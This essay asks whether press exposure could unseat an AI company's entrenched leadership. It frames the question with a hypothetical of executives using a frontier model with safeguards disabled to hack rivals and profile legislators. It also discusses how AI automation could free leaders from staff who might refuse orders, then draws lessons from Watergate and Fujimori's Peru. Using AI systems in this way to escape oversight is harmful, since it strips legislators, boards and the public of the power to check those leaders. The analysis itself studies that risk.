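# Whether press exposure could stop an AI company leadership that had already entrenched itself

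## What an entrenched AI leadership is, and how a published story can cost a leader power

Exposure is the publication of evidence of wrongdoing that those in power wanted hidden. Some presidents, party leaders and company founders have lost their posts after it, and others have kept theirs. The question now is whether exposure could remove the people who run companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some of these people hold their posts on terms that make dismissal very difficult.

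In a hypothetical case, reporters obtain internal records proving that a few executives have been using their company's best model, with its safeguards off, to break into competitors' computers and compile files on the legislators who oversee the industry. A newspaper publishes the records. The executives call the article misleading and do not resign.

A newspaper cannot dismiss an executive, search an office or shut down a data centre, so the effect of a story depends on directors who could call a vote, prosecutors who could open a case, engineers who could refuse to work and customers who could cancel. The story changes what these people know, and perhaps what they know about one another. The executives lose power only if some of these people act and their powers still work against this particular leadership.

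### Four sources of entrenchment

A leadership is entrenched when the people formally entitled to remove it can no longer do so in practice, or can do so only with great difficulty. Entrenchment comes in degrees, and it implies nothing about conduct, since an honest founder can be as hard to remove as a crooked one. Its sources are legal, political, operational and informational. SpaceX, the rocket company that bought the AI developer xAI after xAI had merged with the social network X, can illustrate all four because it had to describe itself to investors before selling shares to the public. These examples show how the company works and are not evidence of misuse.

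Legal entrenchment rests on votes and board seats. Leaders usually secure it with dual-class shares, which give founders and insiders 10 or even 20 votes a share while everyone else gets one. Meta and Google's parent Alphabet have such shares, as does SpaceX (Fortune, 2026). Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, held 85.1% of its votes before the share sale, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX stated in its June 2026 prospectus that only holders of the ten-vote shares could remove Musk as chairman, chief executive or director, and that he would own most of those shares. Public pension officials in California and New York concluded that Musk can lose the job only by voting against himself, as Tully (2026) reported in *‘It’s crazy’*. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), an association of pension funds and other asset owners, added that the arrangement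 has no expiry date and warned that unequal votes "tend to entrench management".

Leaders are politically entrenched when they have allies in government or when the government cannot do without their company. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy launches in the main US national security programme, and all five American crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station. An official who wanted to punish such a supplier would first have to find another company that could launch the government's satellites.

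A leadership is operationally entrenched when it no longer needs the staff who might refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, a reliance that sufficiently advanced AI could end. SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, are developing Macrohard, a platform of software agents intended to carry out entire digital workflows. In the prospectus that described this plan, SpaceX also warned investors that its success depended on attracting and keeping key staff, so at that point it still needed people who could refuse an order.

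Informational entrenchment is influence over what people learn. SpaceX has tied its chatbot Grok closely to X, which carries about 350 million posts a day, and it presents the combination as a competitive advantage. Whoever controls both a large social network and a chatbot that people ask about the news could affect how many people see a damaging story and how it is presented to them. Media capture is an older way to gain this influence. It occurs when those whom news outlets should scrutinise control the outlets through ownership, money, favours or pressure, without formal censorship.

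Legal entrenchment is the easiest kind to see, because somebody has to write it into a charter. Its protection is narrower than it looks, since a charter limits what shareholders can do to a chief executive but not what a prosecutor can do.

### From wrongdoing to loss of power

Between the misuse of a model and the fall of the person responsible lie five links:

1. A source who knows of the wrongdoing hands over evidence.
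2. An outlet checks the evidence and publishes it.
3. An audience learns of it and believes it.
4. An institution with real power over the leader acts, by charging, suing, voting out, defunding or dismissing. This is enforcement.
5. The leader has to comply.

*Transparency and Corruption* (Lindstedt and Naurin, 2005) distinguishes three steps that people who praise openness often treat as one. Transparency means that information is available to anyone who looks for it, publicity means that a broad public has taken it in, and accountability means that the wrongdoer faces consequences. Each step makes the next more likely but does not guarantee it. A document can sit unread in a public archive, and a scandal can be widely known while nobody with authority acts on it.

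Each step depends on the one before, so a single failure stops the process. If the misuse happens inside a group of four people who trust one another, there may be no source. If the only outlet with the records fears a ruinous lawsuit, it may not publish. Readers may think authentic records are forged, or overlook them among a dozen rival claims. A regulator may find that no statute covers what the executives did. And the executives may ignore a court order that nobody is able or willing to enforce.

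If each of the five links holds four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain holds about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If any one link is certain to fail, the chain fails however strong the other four are. In practice the links affect each other: a large, angry audience makes prosecutors bolder, and a prosecutor's subpoena can turn up new sources. Most links also have substitutes. Another editor may take a story that one declines, and a state prosecutor may act where a national regulator does not. A leader who wants to be safe therefore needs to break only one link, but must break it completely, including any substitutes.

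A leader can also make a show of accountability at the fourth link without being punished. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, distinguishes answerability, where people can demand that those in power justify what they did, from enforceability, where people can punish them for it. The executives in the example might answer for their conduct by testifying for six hours, apologising and announcing an internal review, and still keep their jobs.

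### What publication can do

Most obviously, a published story informs people who did not know the facts. This matters most when someone has power over the leader and lacks only that information, such as an outside director whom the executives kept uninformed or a prosecutor who had no grounds to open an investigation.

Publication can also change the behaviour of people who already knew the facts, by making them common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on upward, which lets them act together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the teacher will be late, but each may think nobody else does. When one student says it aloud, they learn nothing new about the teacher, but now they all know that they all know.

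Two hundred engineers could be in the same position as the students, with misuse of a model in place of the lateness. Each may have noticed something, and each may think that a lone objector would lose the job and achieve nothing. The political scientist Michael Chwe, in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* (2015), describes this structure using a march that millions of people would each join if a million others came. Nobody marching and everybody marching are both stable outcomes. People move from one to the other when they receive a message that each knows the rest have received. Chwe also reports an experiment by Eric Arias in a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico. A radio drama against violence towards women had no significant effect on the attitudes of people who heard it alone at home on a CD player, but it did have an effect when organisers played it over the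 village loudspeaker or at community meetings. The experiment covered only one community and measured attitudes, which are easier to change than jobs, but the content was the same in both conditions and only the listeners' awareness of one another differed.

The economists McMillan and Zoido (2004) apply the idea to governments in *How to Subvert Democracy*. Citizens acting together can depose rulers who break the rules, but each citizen benefits from reacting only if many others do too. When a violation is broadcast, everyone learns of it and knows that everyone else has heard. If this is right, how people receive a story matters as well as how many receive it. People who see a story on a front page or an evening bulletin know that many others have seen it, whereas the same number of people could get the same facts from personal feeds and still be unsure who else knows them.

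The remaining effect works before any story exists. Lindstedt and Naurin model an official who takes a bribe if

benefit > probability of being held to account × cost of being held to account.

The probability depends in turn on the chance that the act becomes public and the chance of a sanction once it has. Suppose a misuse is worth 10 to an executive and dismissal would mean a loss of 100. With a 50% chance of publicity and a 40% chance of dismissal after publicity, the expected loss is 20, so the executive refrains. If the executive then acquires most of the votes and the chance of dismissal after publicity drops to 4%, the expected loss falls to 2 and the misuse becomes worthwhile. Even if publicity were certain, the expected loss would be only 4, so better journalism could not restore the deterrent. Embarrassment is also a loss, and a heavy one for some people, but *The uncertain relationship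 between transparency and accountability* (Fox, 2007) observes that the shameless may not be vulnerable to exposure.

There is evidence that the press deters misconduct at ordinary companies. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that after a local newspaper closed, violations at listed companies' local plants and offices rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. Those penalties required an authority able to impose them, so the result applies to a press backed by enforcement. Case histories of famous scandals will tend to understate what the press achieves, because they cover only the cases where deterrence failed and leave out the misconduct that people avoided for fear of a reporter.

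### Who can respond, and what they can withhold

Investors and boards can withhold money from a company's leaders or remove them from office. Under dual-class shares, most investors can only withhold money. An ordinary SpaceX shareholder can sell, which may hurt the share price but doesn't remove anyone. Suing the directors on the company's behalf would require 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the expected offer price, and the bylaws in the prospectus also bar shareholders from bringing class actions.

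Employees are the most likely sources for a story, and once it is published they can put pressure on the leadership by withholding their labour and expertise. Their leverage lasts only as long as the company cannot run without them.

Courts, prosecutors, legislatures and regulators can withhold contracts and licences and, in a criminal case, imprison people. Such a body counts as an independent institution if it can act against a leader without the leader's consent. Of the groups that can respond to a published story, only these institutions can compel a leader to act, while the others can only refuse to cooperate.

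Voters can't choose who runs a company, but they can vote out the politicians who protect it. Customers can stop paying for its products. One cancelled subscription makes almost no difference to a large AI company, so customers, like Chwe's marchers, need to know that others are leaving too.

Each source of entrenchment mainly protects the leadership from one of these groups. Super-voting shares let it outvote investors, automation weakens staff, government dependence on the company restrains officials, and control over information keeps the public uncertain. A leadership protected from one group may still be exposed to the others. For example, police can arrest an executive who holds 85% of the votes. A leadership with all four protections at once would be the hardest to stop.

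### Two positions

On one view, the press is the strongest check on power. Every other check depends on information, since a board, a prosecutor or an electorate can't act on a misuse it has never heard of. The press is also harder to neutralise. A leader can control a court or a legislature with a majority of its members, but must silence every outlet that matters, because any one of them can do the damage alone. The press also reaches the public, and no leader can prevent a mass reaction by buying people off one at a time. McMillan and Zoido, who compared the bribes that Peru's secret-police chief paid to different institutions, state the claim formally. Let V(M, J) be the value of control to a ruler, where M is 1 if the ruler controls the media, J is 1 if the ruler controls the judges, and each is otherwise 0. Media control alone has some value, V(1, 0) > 0, and adding the judges increases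 it, V(1, 1) > V(1, 0). Control of the judges alone is worth nothing, V(0, 1) = 0, because a free press would bring the ruler down anyway. The whole view depends on that last equation, which McMillan and Zoido inferred from one regime's spending and the manner of its fall.

The rival view is that publishing a story weakens a leader only if someone else has the power to act on it. Lindstedt and Naurin tested this across 107 countries. Earlier research had implied that Nigeria, then 108th in the corruption ranking, would rise to about the level of Belgium, in 26th place, if it had Norway's press freedom. When they allowed the effect of press freedom to depend on free elections, the predicted rise was only to the level of Albania, in 81st place, and the estimate was so uncertain that they could not say Nigeria would move at all. *The Impact of Democracy and Press Freedom on Corruption* (2012)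 similarly found, across 170 countries, that elections curb corruption only where the press has some freedom, and vice versa. Both studies compare countries, and a company holds no general elections, so the findings apply to companies only if boards, courts and regulators play the role that voters play in a country. Exposure without enforcement may even backfire. Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describe a politician who coerces voters, loses support when the press reveals it, and makes up the loss by coercing more.

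Both camps accept that the press and the other checks depend on each other. McMillan and Zoido themselves write that checks and balances "form a package", and nobody on the other side thinks a prosecutor can act on a crime that stays secret. The camps disagree about what happens if the other institutions are already weak or compromised when the story appears. If the press is the strongest check, publication should be able to prompt those institutions to act, because judges, directors and allies who had kept quiet can now see that others are about to move. If it is only a trigger, the public should believe the story and the leader should stay in power anyway. The best cases for deciding between the two views are therefore those in which a leader had subdued the other checks before the evidence came out. Cases where the institutions were independent and the leader still survived are hard for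 either view to explain.

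## Watergate, 1972–1974: reporters, prosecutors, Congress and the courts

The Watergate scandal forced Richard Nixon to resign as US president in August 1974. Men working for his re-election campaign had broken into the Democratic Party's offices, and the White House tried to hide its connection with them. The name is now shorthand for revelations that bring down a government, and the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar used it in 2026 when he called revelations in his own country a "Hungarian Watergate". Nixon had tried to bring several institutions under his control, mostly without success, so they could still act against him when the evidence came out. This limits what the case can prove about a leader who has already disabled such institutions. But the case is well documented, because historians have had fifty years and Nixon's own recordings to work out who did what.

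### Exposure before the election

On 17 June 1972 a guard at the Watergate complex in Washington noticed a door taped open and called the police, who arrested five men inside the headquarters of the Democratic National Committee. The men had planted listening devices there about three weeks earlier and had come back to fix them. City police would normally have handled a burglary themselves, but the wiretapping equipment and the political setting brought in the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

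The FBI and the federal prosecutors could search premises and compel people to produce records. Edward Jay Epstein, in an article printed in the University Daily Kansan (1973), concluded that they had almost all the pertinent facts within a week. They traced the burglars' $100 bills to a Miami bank in five days, and in the burglars' belongings they found signs of a link to Howard Hunt, a White House consultant. Alfred Baldwin, a former FBI agent who had manned the listening post, described the whole operation to them. On 15 September a grand jury indicted the burglars, Hunt and Gordon Liddy, who had helped plan the break-in, but nobody above them. Nixon had already announced that his counsel, John Dean, had looked into the matter and found no one in the White House involved.

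Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein, who covered the story for The Washington Post, could not compel anyone to cooperate, so they depended on willing sources. One was Mark Felt, the second-ranking official at the FBI, who kept his role secret until 2005. The Washington Post's *Watergate Chronology* lists several major reports the paper published before the November 1972 election. On 1 August, the paper reported that a $25,000 cheque apparently meant for Nixon's campaign had ended up in a burglar's bank account. On 29 September, it reported that John Mitchell, while attorney general, had controlled a secret fund for gathering intelligence on the Democrats. On 10 October, it reported the FBI's finding that the break-in was part of a massive campaign of spying and sabotage on behalf of Nixon's re-election.

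Four weeks later Nixon won more than 60% of the vote and 49 of the 50 states. A source had talked and a newspaper had published, but in October 48% of Americans still did not recognise the word "Watergate", according to Poynter (2007). Most of the press gave the affair little coverage. The Post ran 201 staff-written stories on it by the end of the year, while The New York Times ran 99 and the Los Angeles Times 45. CBS ran two special reports on its evening news just before the election, but cut the second to eight minutes after the administration complained. In Congress, the House Banking Committee voted against issuing subpoenas in October, even though it had a Democratic majority.

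### From the trial to the resignation

The trial of the seven men opened on 8 January 1973 before Judge John Sirica. Five pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Liddy and James McCord, a burglar who had been the campaign's security man. Sirica did not believe the whole story had come out. McCord, facing a long prison sentence from Sirica, wrote to him that high White House officials had pressed the defendants to plead guilty and that some had lied under oath. Sirica read the letter in court on 23 March. The Ford Library and Museum treats its release as the moment a police story became a political one. By 30 April Nixon's closest aides, H. R. Haldeman and John Ehrlichman, had resigned, along with the attorney general, and Nixon had dismissed Dean.

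The Senate had meanwhile voted unanimously, on 7 February, to set up an investigating committee of four Democrats and three Republicans under Sam Ervin of North Carolina. It could subpoena witnesses and question them under oath. According to the U.S. Senate's *Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities*, Ervin threatened to have Nixon's aides arrested when Nixon forbade them to testify, and Nixon gave way. Dean then testified on live television that the president had approved plans for a cover-up. It was his word against Nixon's until 16 July, when Alexander Butterfield, a former aide, revealed that Nixon had been recording his own conversations.

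The Senate committee sued for the tapes and lost, because the courts held that they had no jurisdiction. The new attorney general, Elliot Richardson, had appointed Archibald Cox as special prosecutor in May. Cox subpoenaed the tapes for a criminal investigation, and the courts ruled in his favour. On Saturday 20 October Nixon ordered Richardson to dismiss Cox. Richardson and his deputy resigned instead, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. According to Bates (2019), in *Road Map to Impeachment Proceedings?*, the uproar over this "Saturday Night Massacre" was so great that Nixon agreed to comply with the subpoena and accept a new special prosecutor. Bork appointed Leon Jaworski on 1 November. Jaworski inherited Cox's lawyers partly by luck, because a draft of Nixon's order had dismissed them too and somebody accidentally dropped that passage.

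In March 1974 Jaworski's grand jury gave Sirica a briefcase of evidence, which he allowed to go to the House Judiciary Committee. The committee was considering impeachment, a formal charge by the House of Representatives on which the Senate then holds a trial. In April Jaworski subpoenaed 64 more recordings. Nixon released only edited transcripts and asked the trial court to quash the subpoena, and Jaworski took the dispute to the Supreme Court. The Court ruled against Nixon on 24 July, and the committee adopted three articles of impeachment between 27 and 30 July. On 5 August the public learned that, on a tape made six days after the burglary, Nixon had agreed to use the CIA to obstruct the FBI's investigation. He resigned on 9 August, before the full House had voted. The July and August dates come from the National Archives chronology in The Irish Times' *Watergate*.

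From break-in to resignation took almost 26 months, and 22 of them came after the Post's story about the sabotage campaign.

### Who found the facts, and who made them matter

Epstein thought the press had taken credit for other people's work, and Stanley Kutler, a leading historian of the scandal, agreed. Feldstein (2004), a journalism professor and former investigative reporter, described the dispute and cited Kutler's finding that the Post's reporting "closely tracked the FBI's work" and that the newspapers mostly revealed what investigators already knew. Epstein's one notable exception was the Post's reporting on Donald Segretti, who ran dirty tricks against Democratic candidates. Prosecutors had put that matter aside because it had no direct connection with the burglary, but the Post pursued it through Segretti's acquaintances.

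The media scholar W. Joseph Campbell, who calls the popular account of Watergate the "heroic-journalist myth", argues in The Conversation that Woodward and Bernstein missed decisive parts of the affair, including the tapes and the hush money paid to the burglars. His criticism of the Post is fair, but it applies less to the press as a whole, because Seymour Hersh of The New York Times documented the hush money in January 1973, as Oxford University Press (2009) notes, two months before McCord's letter became public.

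Epstein and Kutler have much the better case on who dug up the evidence. Kutler also made a bolder claim, that independent courts and a Democratic Congress would have forced Nixon out even if coverage had been cautious and passive. Bernstein dismissed this as "dubious 'if' history", and it is hard to reconcile with how the Democrats behaved. Their committee had declined to issue subpoenas before the election, and in the spring of 1973 their House leaders discouraged talk of impeachment. Barbara Jordan, a Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, later said that without Jaworski "we were never going to" use the committee's power to act. But she credited a prosecutor rather than a newspaper, and Bernstein's objection applies equally to his own side, because nobody can prove that the cover-up would have held without the Post, though the CBS newsman Dan Rather told Feldstein that the record clearly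 showed it.

Woodward and Katharine Graham, the Post's publisher, were among those with the most to gain from crediting the press with Nixon's fall, but both rejected that account. Woodward told Feldstein, "To say that the press brought down Nixon, that's horseshit." Soon after the resignation, Graham wrote to her two reporters that the courts, grand juries and congressional committees deserved credit and that "We didn't bring him down". Both still thought the reporting had an effect. Woodward said that Ervin had telephoned with questions about the stories, and that Sirica had admitted they influenced his decision to get tough. Graham believed that McCord might never have written his letter if the coverage had stopped.

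These are the recollections of interested parties, and Ervin and Sirica were dead by the time Feldstein wrote. Yet better evidence may not exist. Feldstein points out that officials who admit they acted because of a newspaper story also admit they hadn't done their job beforehand. Government papers, which historians like Kutler work from, will therefore tend to understate the press's role.

### What coverage did while voters were not listening

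If almost half the country had not heard of Watergate, public anger can hardly explain the effect of the 1972 stories. But the stories could still influence a few dozen people in Washington who read the Post every morning and had some power over the case. Dean, who was inside the White House at the time, thought the paper had done "just enough to keep the story alive" and had lent legitimacy to the officials investigating the case, though it had not solved the case itself. The Senate set up its committee only three months after Nixon's landslide re-election.

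Schudson (1992), in *A Study in Mythology*, lists others who helped the Post keep the affair in public view: the Democratic candidate George McGovern, who talked about it throughout the campaign; General Accounting Office auditors; the pressure group Common Cause; and the Democratic Party, whose lawsuit forced further disclosures. All of them needed newspapers to report what they said or found, but they did not depend on Woodward and Bernstein to find it.

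Coverage may also have protected the investigators. The three federal prosecutors on the case worked in a Justice Department whose leaders Nixon had chosen, and they were subpoenaing Mitchell and some of the president's closest advisers. Holland (2012), in *Watergate Reconsidered*, argues that nobody in the department dared question the prosecutors while the story was in the news, and regards this as perhaps the most important thing the press did. The argument is plausible but hard to verify, because it explains why an order to stop was never given. One of the three, Seymour Glanzer, either did not notice this protection or had less of it than Holland claims. He told Feldstein that the idea of Woodward and Bernstein as a great investigative team was "a bunch of baloney" and that the reporters had followed behind the prosecutors.

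The evidence about Felt is firmer. Gage (2012), in *Deep Throat, Watergate, and the Bureaucratic Politics of the FBI*, recounts that the White House suspected him of leaking by the end of 1972, and that Nixon chose not to dismiss him for fear that he would disclose more. That fear made sense only because several outlets would have printed whatever Felt gave them. It protected him only temporarily, and he was out of the bureau by late June 1973, but by then Dean was about to testify. A source evidently doesn't need admirable motives to provide good evidence. Holland thinks Felt wanted to discredit the acting director of the FBI and take the job, while Gage puts more weight on his wish to keep the bureau independent of the White House.

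The stories also made the cover-up harder to maintain. The White House flatly denied each one, and when the first parts of the cover story gave way in 1973, those denials had used up the trust Nixon then needed. It is harder to say how much of the pressure on McCord came from the press. Holland is confident that press reports influenced Sirica's harsh sentences, but lawyers around the courthouse had called the judge "Maximum John" long before Watergate.

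### Public opinion moved late

*How the Watergate crisis eroded public support for Richard Nixon* (Kohut, 2014) reports that 83% of Americans had heard or read about Watergate by April 1973, after the trial and McCord's letter. The Senate hearings then reached an audience that no newspaper could, and 71% told Gallup they had watched some of them live. The share who considered the affair a serious matter rather than just politics rose from 31% to 53%. Only the senators could make Dean answer questions, but they needed television to show his answers to most of the country at once.

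Disapproving of Nixon was different from wanting him out of office, and *Public Opinion on Impeachment* (Murray, 2017) traces both opinions through the Gallup polls.

| Gallup poll | Approved of Nixon | Wanted him removed | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late June 1973 | 44% | 19% | Senate hearings under way |
| August 1973 | 31% | 26% | Butterfield reveals the tapes |
| Early November 1973 | 27% | 38% | Cox dismissed, Jaworski appointed |
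| Spring to mid-July 1974 | 24–25% | 46–48% | House committee at work |
| Early August 1974 | 24% | 57% | Supreme Court ruling and committee votes |

Gallup reworded its question about removal in the spring of 1974, so part of the rise from 38% to 46% may reflect the new wording. Most Americans supported removal only after the Court had ruled and the committee had voted, when enforcement was already far advanced. The press therefore did not force Congress to act by arousing the public. Murray infers that people were influenced by Congress as much as by the news.

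Unpopularity did not remove Nixon either. He stayed in office for more than nine months after his approval rating first fell into the twenties. Jonathan Rauch, quoted by Political Wire (2017), says this was because the approval that mattered was among Republicans.

The exception to this slowness was the weekend of the Saturday Night Massacre. Gallup's *More Said 'Fire Nixon' After Nixon Fired Cox* reports that three in ten people interviewed before Cox's dismissal wanted Nixon removed from office, compared with 45% of those interviewed in the next two days. Each figure comes from only half a poll, which is a small sample, and support for removal fell to 28% later that month, after Nixon had promised to release the tapes. Still, he had made that promise. The public learned immediately that he had disabled the office most dangerous to him, and within two weeks he had lost the benefit of doing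 so.

This is the closest Watergate comes to testing whether publicity can restore a check that a leader has just removed. Publicity did restore it, with help from Congress, where the Speaker of the House responded by authorising a preliminary impeachment inquiry. Reporters needed no secret source because the president had acted openly.

### Which institution could have saved Nixon

Suppose that Nixon had fully controlled one of the bodies ranged against him and that the rest had behaved as they did.

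Control of the Post alone would probably not have been enough to contain the story. Felt was also leaking to Time magazine, the Los Angeles Times had published Baldwin's on-the-record account in October 1972, and Hersh was pursuing the story for The New York Times. The White House tried to frighten the press by wiretapping reporters, auditing their taxes and filing antitrust charges against all three television networks. *Ben Bradlee and Watergate* (McCartney, 1973) also describes a thinly veiled White House challenge to the Post's lucrative television licences in Florida. These efforts achieved little apart from the shortened CBS report. Control of every major outlet would have helped Nixon much more, especially in October 1973, when he needed the country not to react to Cox's dismissal.

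He came closer to controlling the FBI. After its long-serving director J. Edgar Hoover died in May 1972, Nixon appointed an outsider, Patrick Gray, and told him to ensure the bureau's "complete loyalty". Gray let White House officials sit in on interviews and burned files at Dean's request, but his agents kept investigating and Felt kept leaking. Nixon controlled the director's office but not the staff, which would be less of a problem for a company's leaders if software did the staff's work. A wholly obedient FBI might have confined the case to the burglars, although a state prosecutor in Florida had independently subpoenaed the bank records that showed where their money came from.

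The special prosecutor's office is the most likely answer. The Senate committee had already lost its lawsuit, so a compliant successor to Cox would have ended the only effort that actually got the tapes through the courts, and would not have sent the House the briefcase of evidence. Kutler himself thought that such evidence was needed "to nail the president of the United States", and Campbell takes him to have meant that Nixon would otherwise probably have served out his term. If so, the outcome depended on luck as well as on independent institutions, because Nixon had made the recordings himself and had not destroyed them. Glanzer thought his failure to destroy them mattered more than anything the newspapers did.

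A friendly Supreme Court could still have kept the remaining tapes from Jaworski. Nixon had appointed the chief justice, Warren Burger, and had said in public that he would obey only a "definitive" decision, as Schlager Group's *United States v. Nixon* records. Burger wrote the opinion against him, and one justice stood aside because he had worked in the administration. The vote was 8–0, so Nixon could not credibly deny that the decision was definitive. To defy it, he would have needed his party's support in an impeachment trial. Conviction takes two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 loyal senators can save a president whatever the courts, the press and the public think. The Democrats could not reach two-thirds on their own, and even in early August about two-thirds of House Republicans still opposed impeachment. Nixon obeyed the Court, the tape of his conversation about the CIA came out, and within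 days he no longer had the support of 34 senators.

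## Peru, 2000: one broadcast against a government that had paid off television

Alberto Fujimori, president of Peru from 1990 to 2000, got much further than Nixon in disabling the bodies that could remove him. By his last year in office, his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, was paying judges, members of Congress and the owners of almost every television channel. On 14 September 2000, a small cable channel showed a tape of Montesinos bribing a congressman. Two days later Fujimori promised early elections in which he would not stand, and in November he resigned while in Tokyo. If a published story can only prompt other institutions to act, this one should have achieved little, because Montesinos had already bought most of them.

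### What Montesinos bought

Fujimori subdued the courts by force before anyone bribed them. In April 1992, with the army behind him, he closed Congress, suspended the constitution and dismissed large numbers of judges and prosecutors, as *The Permanent Coup* (2005) recounts. Because the United States and the Organization of American States (OAS) objected, he held elections for a new congress. It wrote a constitution that let presidents seek re-election, and he easily won a second term in 1995. By 1997 almost three-quarters of Peru's judges held provisional posts, so the government could dismiss them. When three members of the Constitutional Tribunal said that year that he could not run again, Congress removed them, which left the tribunal without a quorum.

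Montesinos bought the cooperation of many of those who were left. The army had expelled him as a young officer on charges of selling secrets to the United States, and he had then worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. He made the people he bribed sign receipts and filmed them taking the cash, so that he had evidence to use against them. McMillan and Zoido used the receipts and tapes to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000. He spent more than $3 million a month on television, compared with less than $300,000 on politicians, most of whom got $5,000 to $20,000 each, and roughly $250,000 on judges. Receipts support only about $100,000 of the figure for judges, and the rest is a guess about judges whose payments are unknown.

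Under their contract with Montesinos, the owners of Channel 2 received $500,000 a month. In return, they let him review each day's news before it aired and promised not to broadcast any interview with a candidate without his written approval. The contract referred to him only as "the Contractor", and he kept the sole copy. Owners of other channels took favours instead of cash, such as help with a lawsuit. The state also became the country's biggest advertiser, increasing its spending by 52% between 1997 and 1999.

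Channel 2 had changed hands before it signed. Its previous majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, had broadcast reports in 1997 on the torture of intelligence agents and on Montesinos's income, which far exceeded his salary. The government stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own a television channel, so a compliant judge handed control to the minority shareholders. Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months earlier. Confiscation worked, but it drew more public opposition than paying the other owners did, including demonstrations in Lima, a protest from the Catholic bishops and a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives.

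Media capture suited Peru better than censorship because the government needed Washington and the OAS to accept it as a democracy, and a country with hostile newspapers on sale looks like one. Montesinos did not bribe the independent papers. He told an associate that the 80,000 copies of El Comercio, the leading broadsheet, did not matter, whereas Channel 4 reached two million people. He also paid nothing to Canal N, El Comercio's cable news channel. Most Peruvians could not afford its monthly fee, and it had only tens of thousands of viewers. McMillan and Zoido add that he may have wanted to buy it and failed, because the family behind El Comercio valued its reputation and was not short of money.

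### Earlier stories that changed little

The independent press had already reported allegations against the government. In February 2000 El Comercio reported that a party in Fujimori's alliance had forged more than a million signatures to register for the election, and four participants described how they had done it. According to the *U.S. Department of State Country Report on Human Rights Practices 2000* (2001), a prosecutor charged the witnesses, and Congress cleared the legislators linked to the scheme. In May the journalist Fabián Salazar said that intelligence agents had broken into his office, taken videotapes that incriminated officials and sawed his arm to the bone.

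Fujimori won his third term that month in a run-off that his opponent, Alejandro Toledo, had abandoned in protest at the conditions. Almost 30% of the ballots were spoiled. In July about 100,000 people gathered in Lima to protest against the inauguration, but Fujimori took office.

The July protests are a problem for McMillan and Zoido's argument that television matters because it creates common knowledge. The marchers already knew that others shared their opposition, yet they had not removed anybody from power. The tape did inform many more people, and it gave them proof of what they had only suspected. If it also had an effect that the protests could not, that effect was probably on people closer to Fujimori than the marchers were.

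### From broadcast to removal in ten weeks

Fernando Olivera, an opposition congressman, played the tape at a press conference in a Lima hotel. It showed Montesinos giving $15,000 to Alberto Kouri, who had won his seat for the opposition and then joined Fujimori's party. Nobody has established who took the tape from Montesinos's office. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and reminded them that they would fall with him. Canal N showed the tape repeatedly, and the bribed channels then started showing it too. McMillan and Zoido suggest that too many people had by then seen it or heard about it for those channels to ignore it. Kouri may have made the story harder to ignore by going on television to say that the money was a personal loan.

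Most of the dates below come from Feinstein (2002), in *The Peruvian Townsend Commission Report and Declassified U.S. Documentation*.

| Date in 2000 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Canal N | Broadcast the tape |
| 15 September | Fujimori | Asked Montesinos to quit |
| 16 September | Fujimori | Promised new elections without himself as a candidate, and the end of the intelligence service |
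| 20 September | US State Department | Told its embassy that contact with Montesinos was over |
| By 21 September | Armed forces | Declared support for Fujimori |
| 23 September | Montesinos | Fled to Panama |
| October | Congress | Voted to dismantle the intelligence service |
| 13–19 November | Fujimori | Left the country and resigned from Tokyo |
| 21 November | Congress | Rejected the resignation and removed him for "moral incapacity" |

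Fujimori gave way two days after the broadcast, before any of the institutions in the table had acted openly against him. He still had the congressional majority that Montesinos had bought, and his new term ran until 2005. In Watergate, Nixon resigned 22 months after the Washington Post's story about the sabotage campaign.

Fujimori may have been responding to a threat that the public could not see. The Independent reported that Carlos Ferrero, a congressman who had broken with Fujimori's party over the third term, said Fujimori would never have made the announcement if he had still had the army's support. The generals, who had been taking orders from Montesinos, stayed silent for four days, then backed both the president and Montesinos's dismissal. Officials in Washington took seriously the danger of a coup by officers loyal to Montesinos and pressed Panama to take him in for that reason,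 according to the New York Times' *U.S. Says Asylum In Panama Helped Avert A Coup In Peru* (2000). But a former intelligence official quoted in *Peru's Coup Rumors Suspected As Ruse* thought that the military command and the intelligence service had invented the coup threat to help Montesinos escape trial.

The public evidence does not show whether the army's silence meant that it had abandoned Fujimori or that it was still protecting Montesinos. Either way, the tape set the two men against each other. Montesinos's recordings had protected him from dismissal because he could use them to destroy the president. After the broadcast, Fujimori had to threaten him with dismissal anyway, and Montesinos replied that he could "set the prairie on fire".

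The American response was quick but less decisive. The embassy judged the tape "clearly authentic" within a day, partly because its staff recognised the office. Washington ordered an end to contact with Montesinos only after Fujimori had promised to go, so the order can't have caused the promise.

Fujimori also did not lose power when he promised to leave. Four days after the broadcast, Human Rights Watch (2000) noted that Montesinos still controlled the intelligence service that Fujimori had promised to abolish. In October the government proposed an amnesty for human rights crimes committed since 1995, and Montesinos came back from Panama. Fujimori then led a brief, heavily publicised hunt for him, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press 2000* (2001). For several weeks it was quite possible that Fujimori would arrange his own departure, with immunity for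 his allies. By mid-November the opposition had won control of Congress, and Fujimori had fled the country. Congress then removed him from office, and its presiding officer, the opposition politician Valentín Paniagua, succeeded him.

The OAS talks offer the clearest comparison of before and after the broadcast, because the same organisation was dealing with the same government. In June the OAS sent a delegation to discuss democratic reforms, with a mandate that ruled out discussing new elections. Talks between the government, the opposition and civic groups began on that basis in August. By the end of October, as Human Rights Watch records, they had produced an agreement to vote by 8 April 2001. The tape made new elections possible, but the parties would have found it much harder to agree on them in six weeks if they had not already been meeting.

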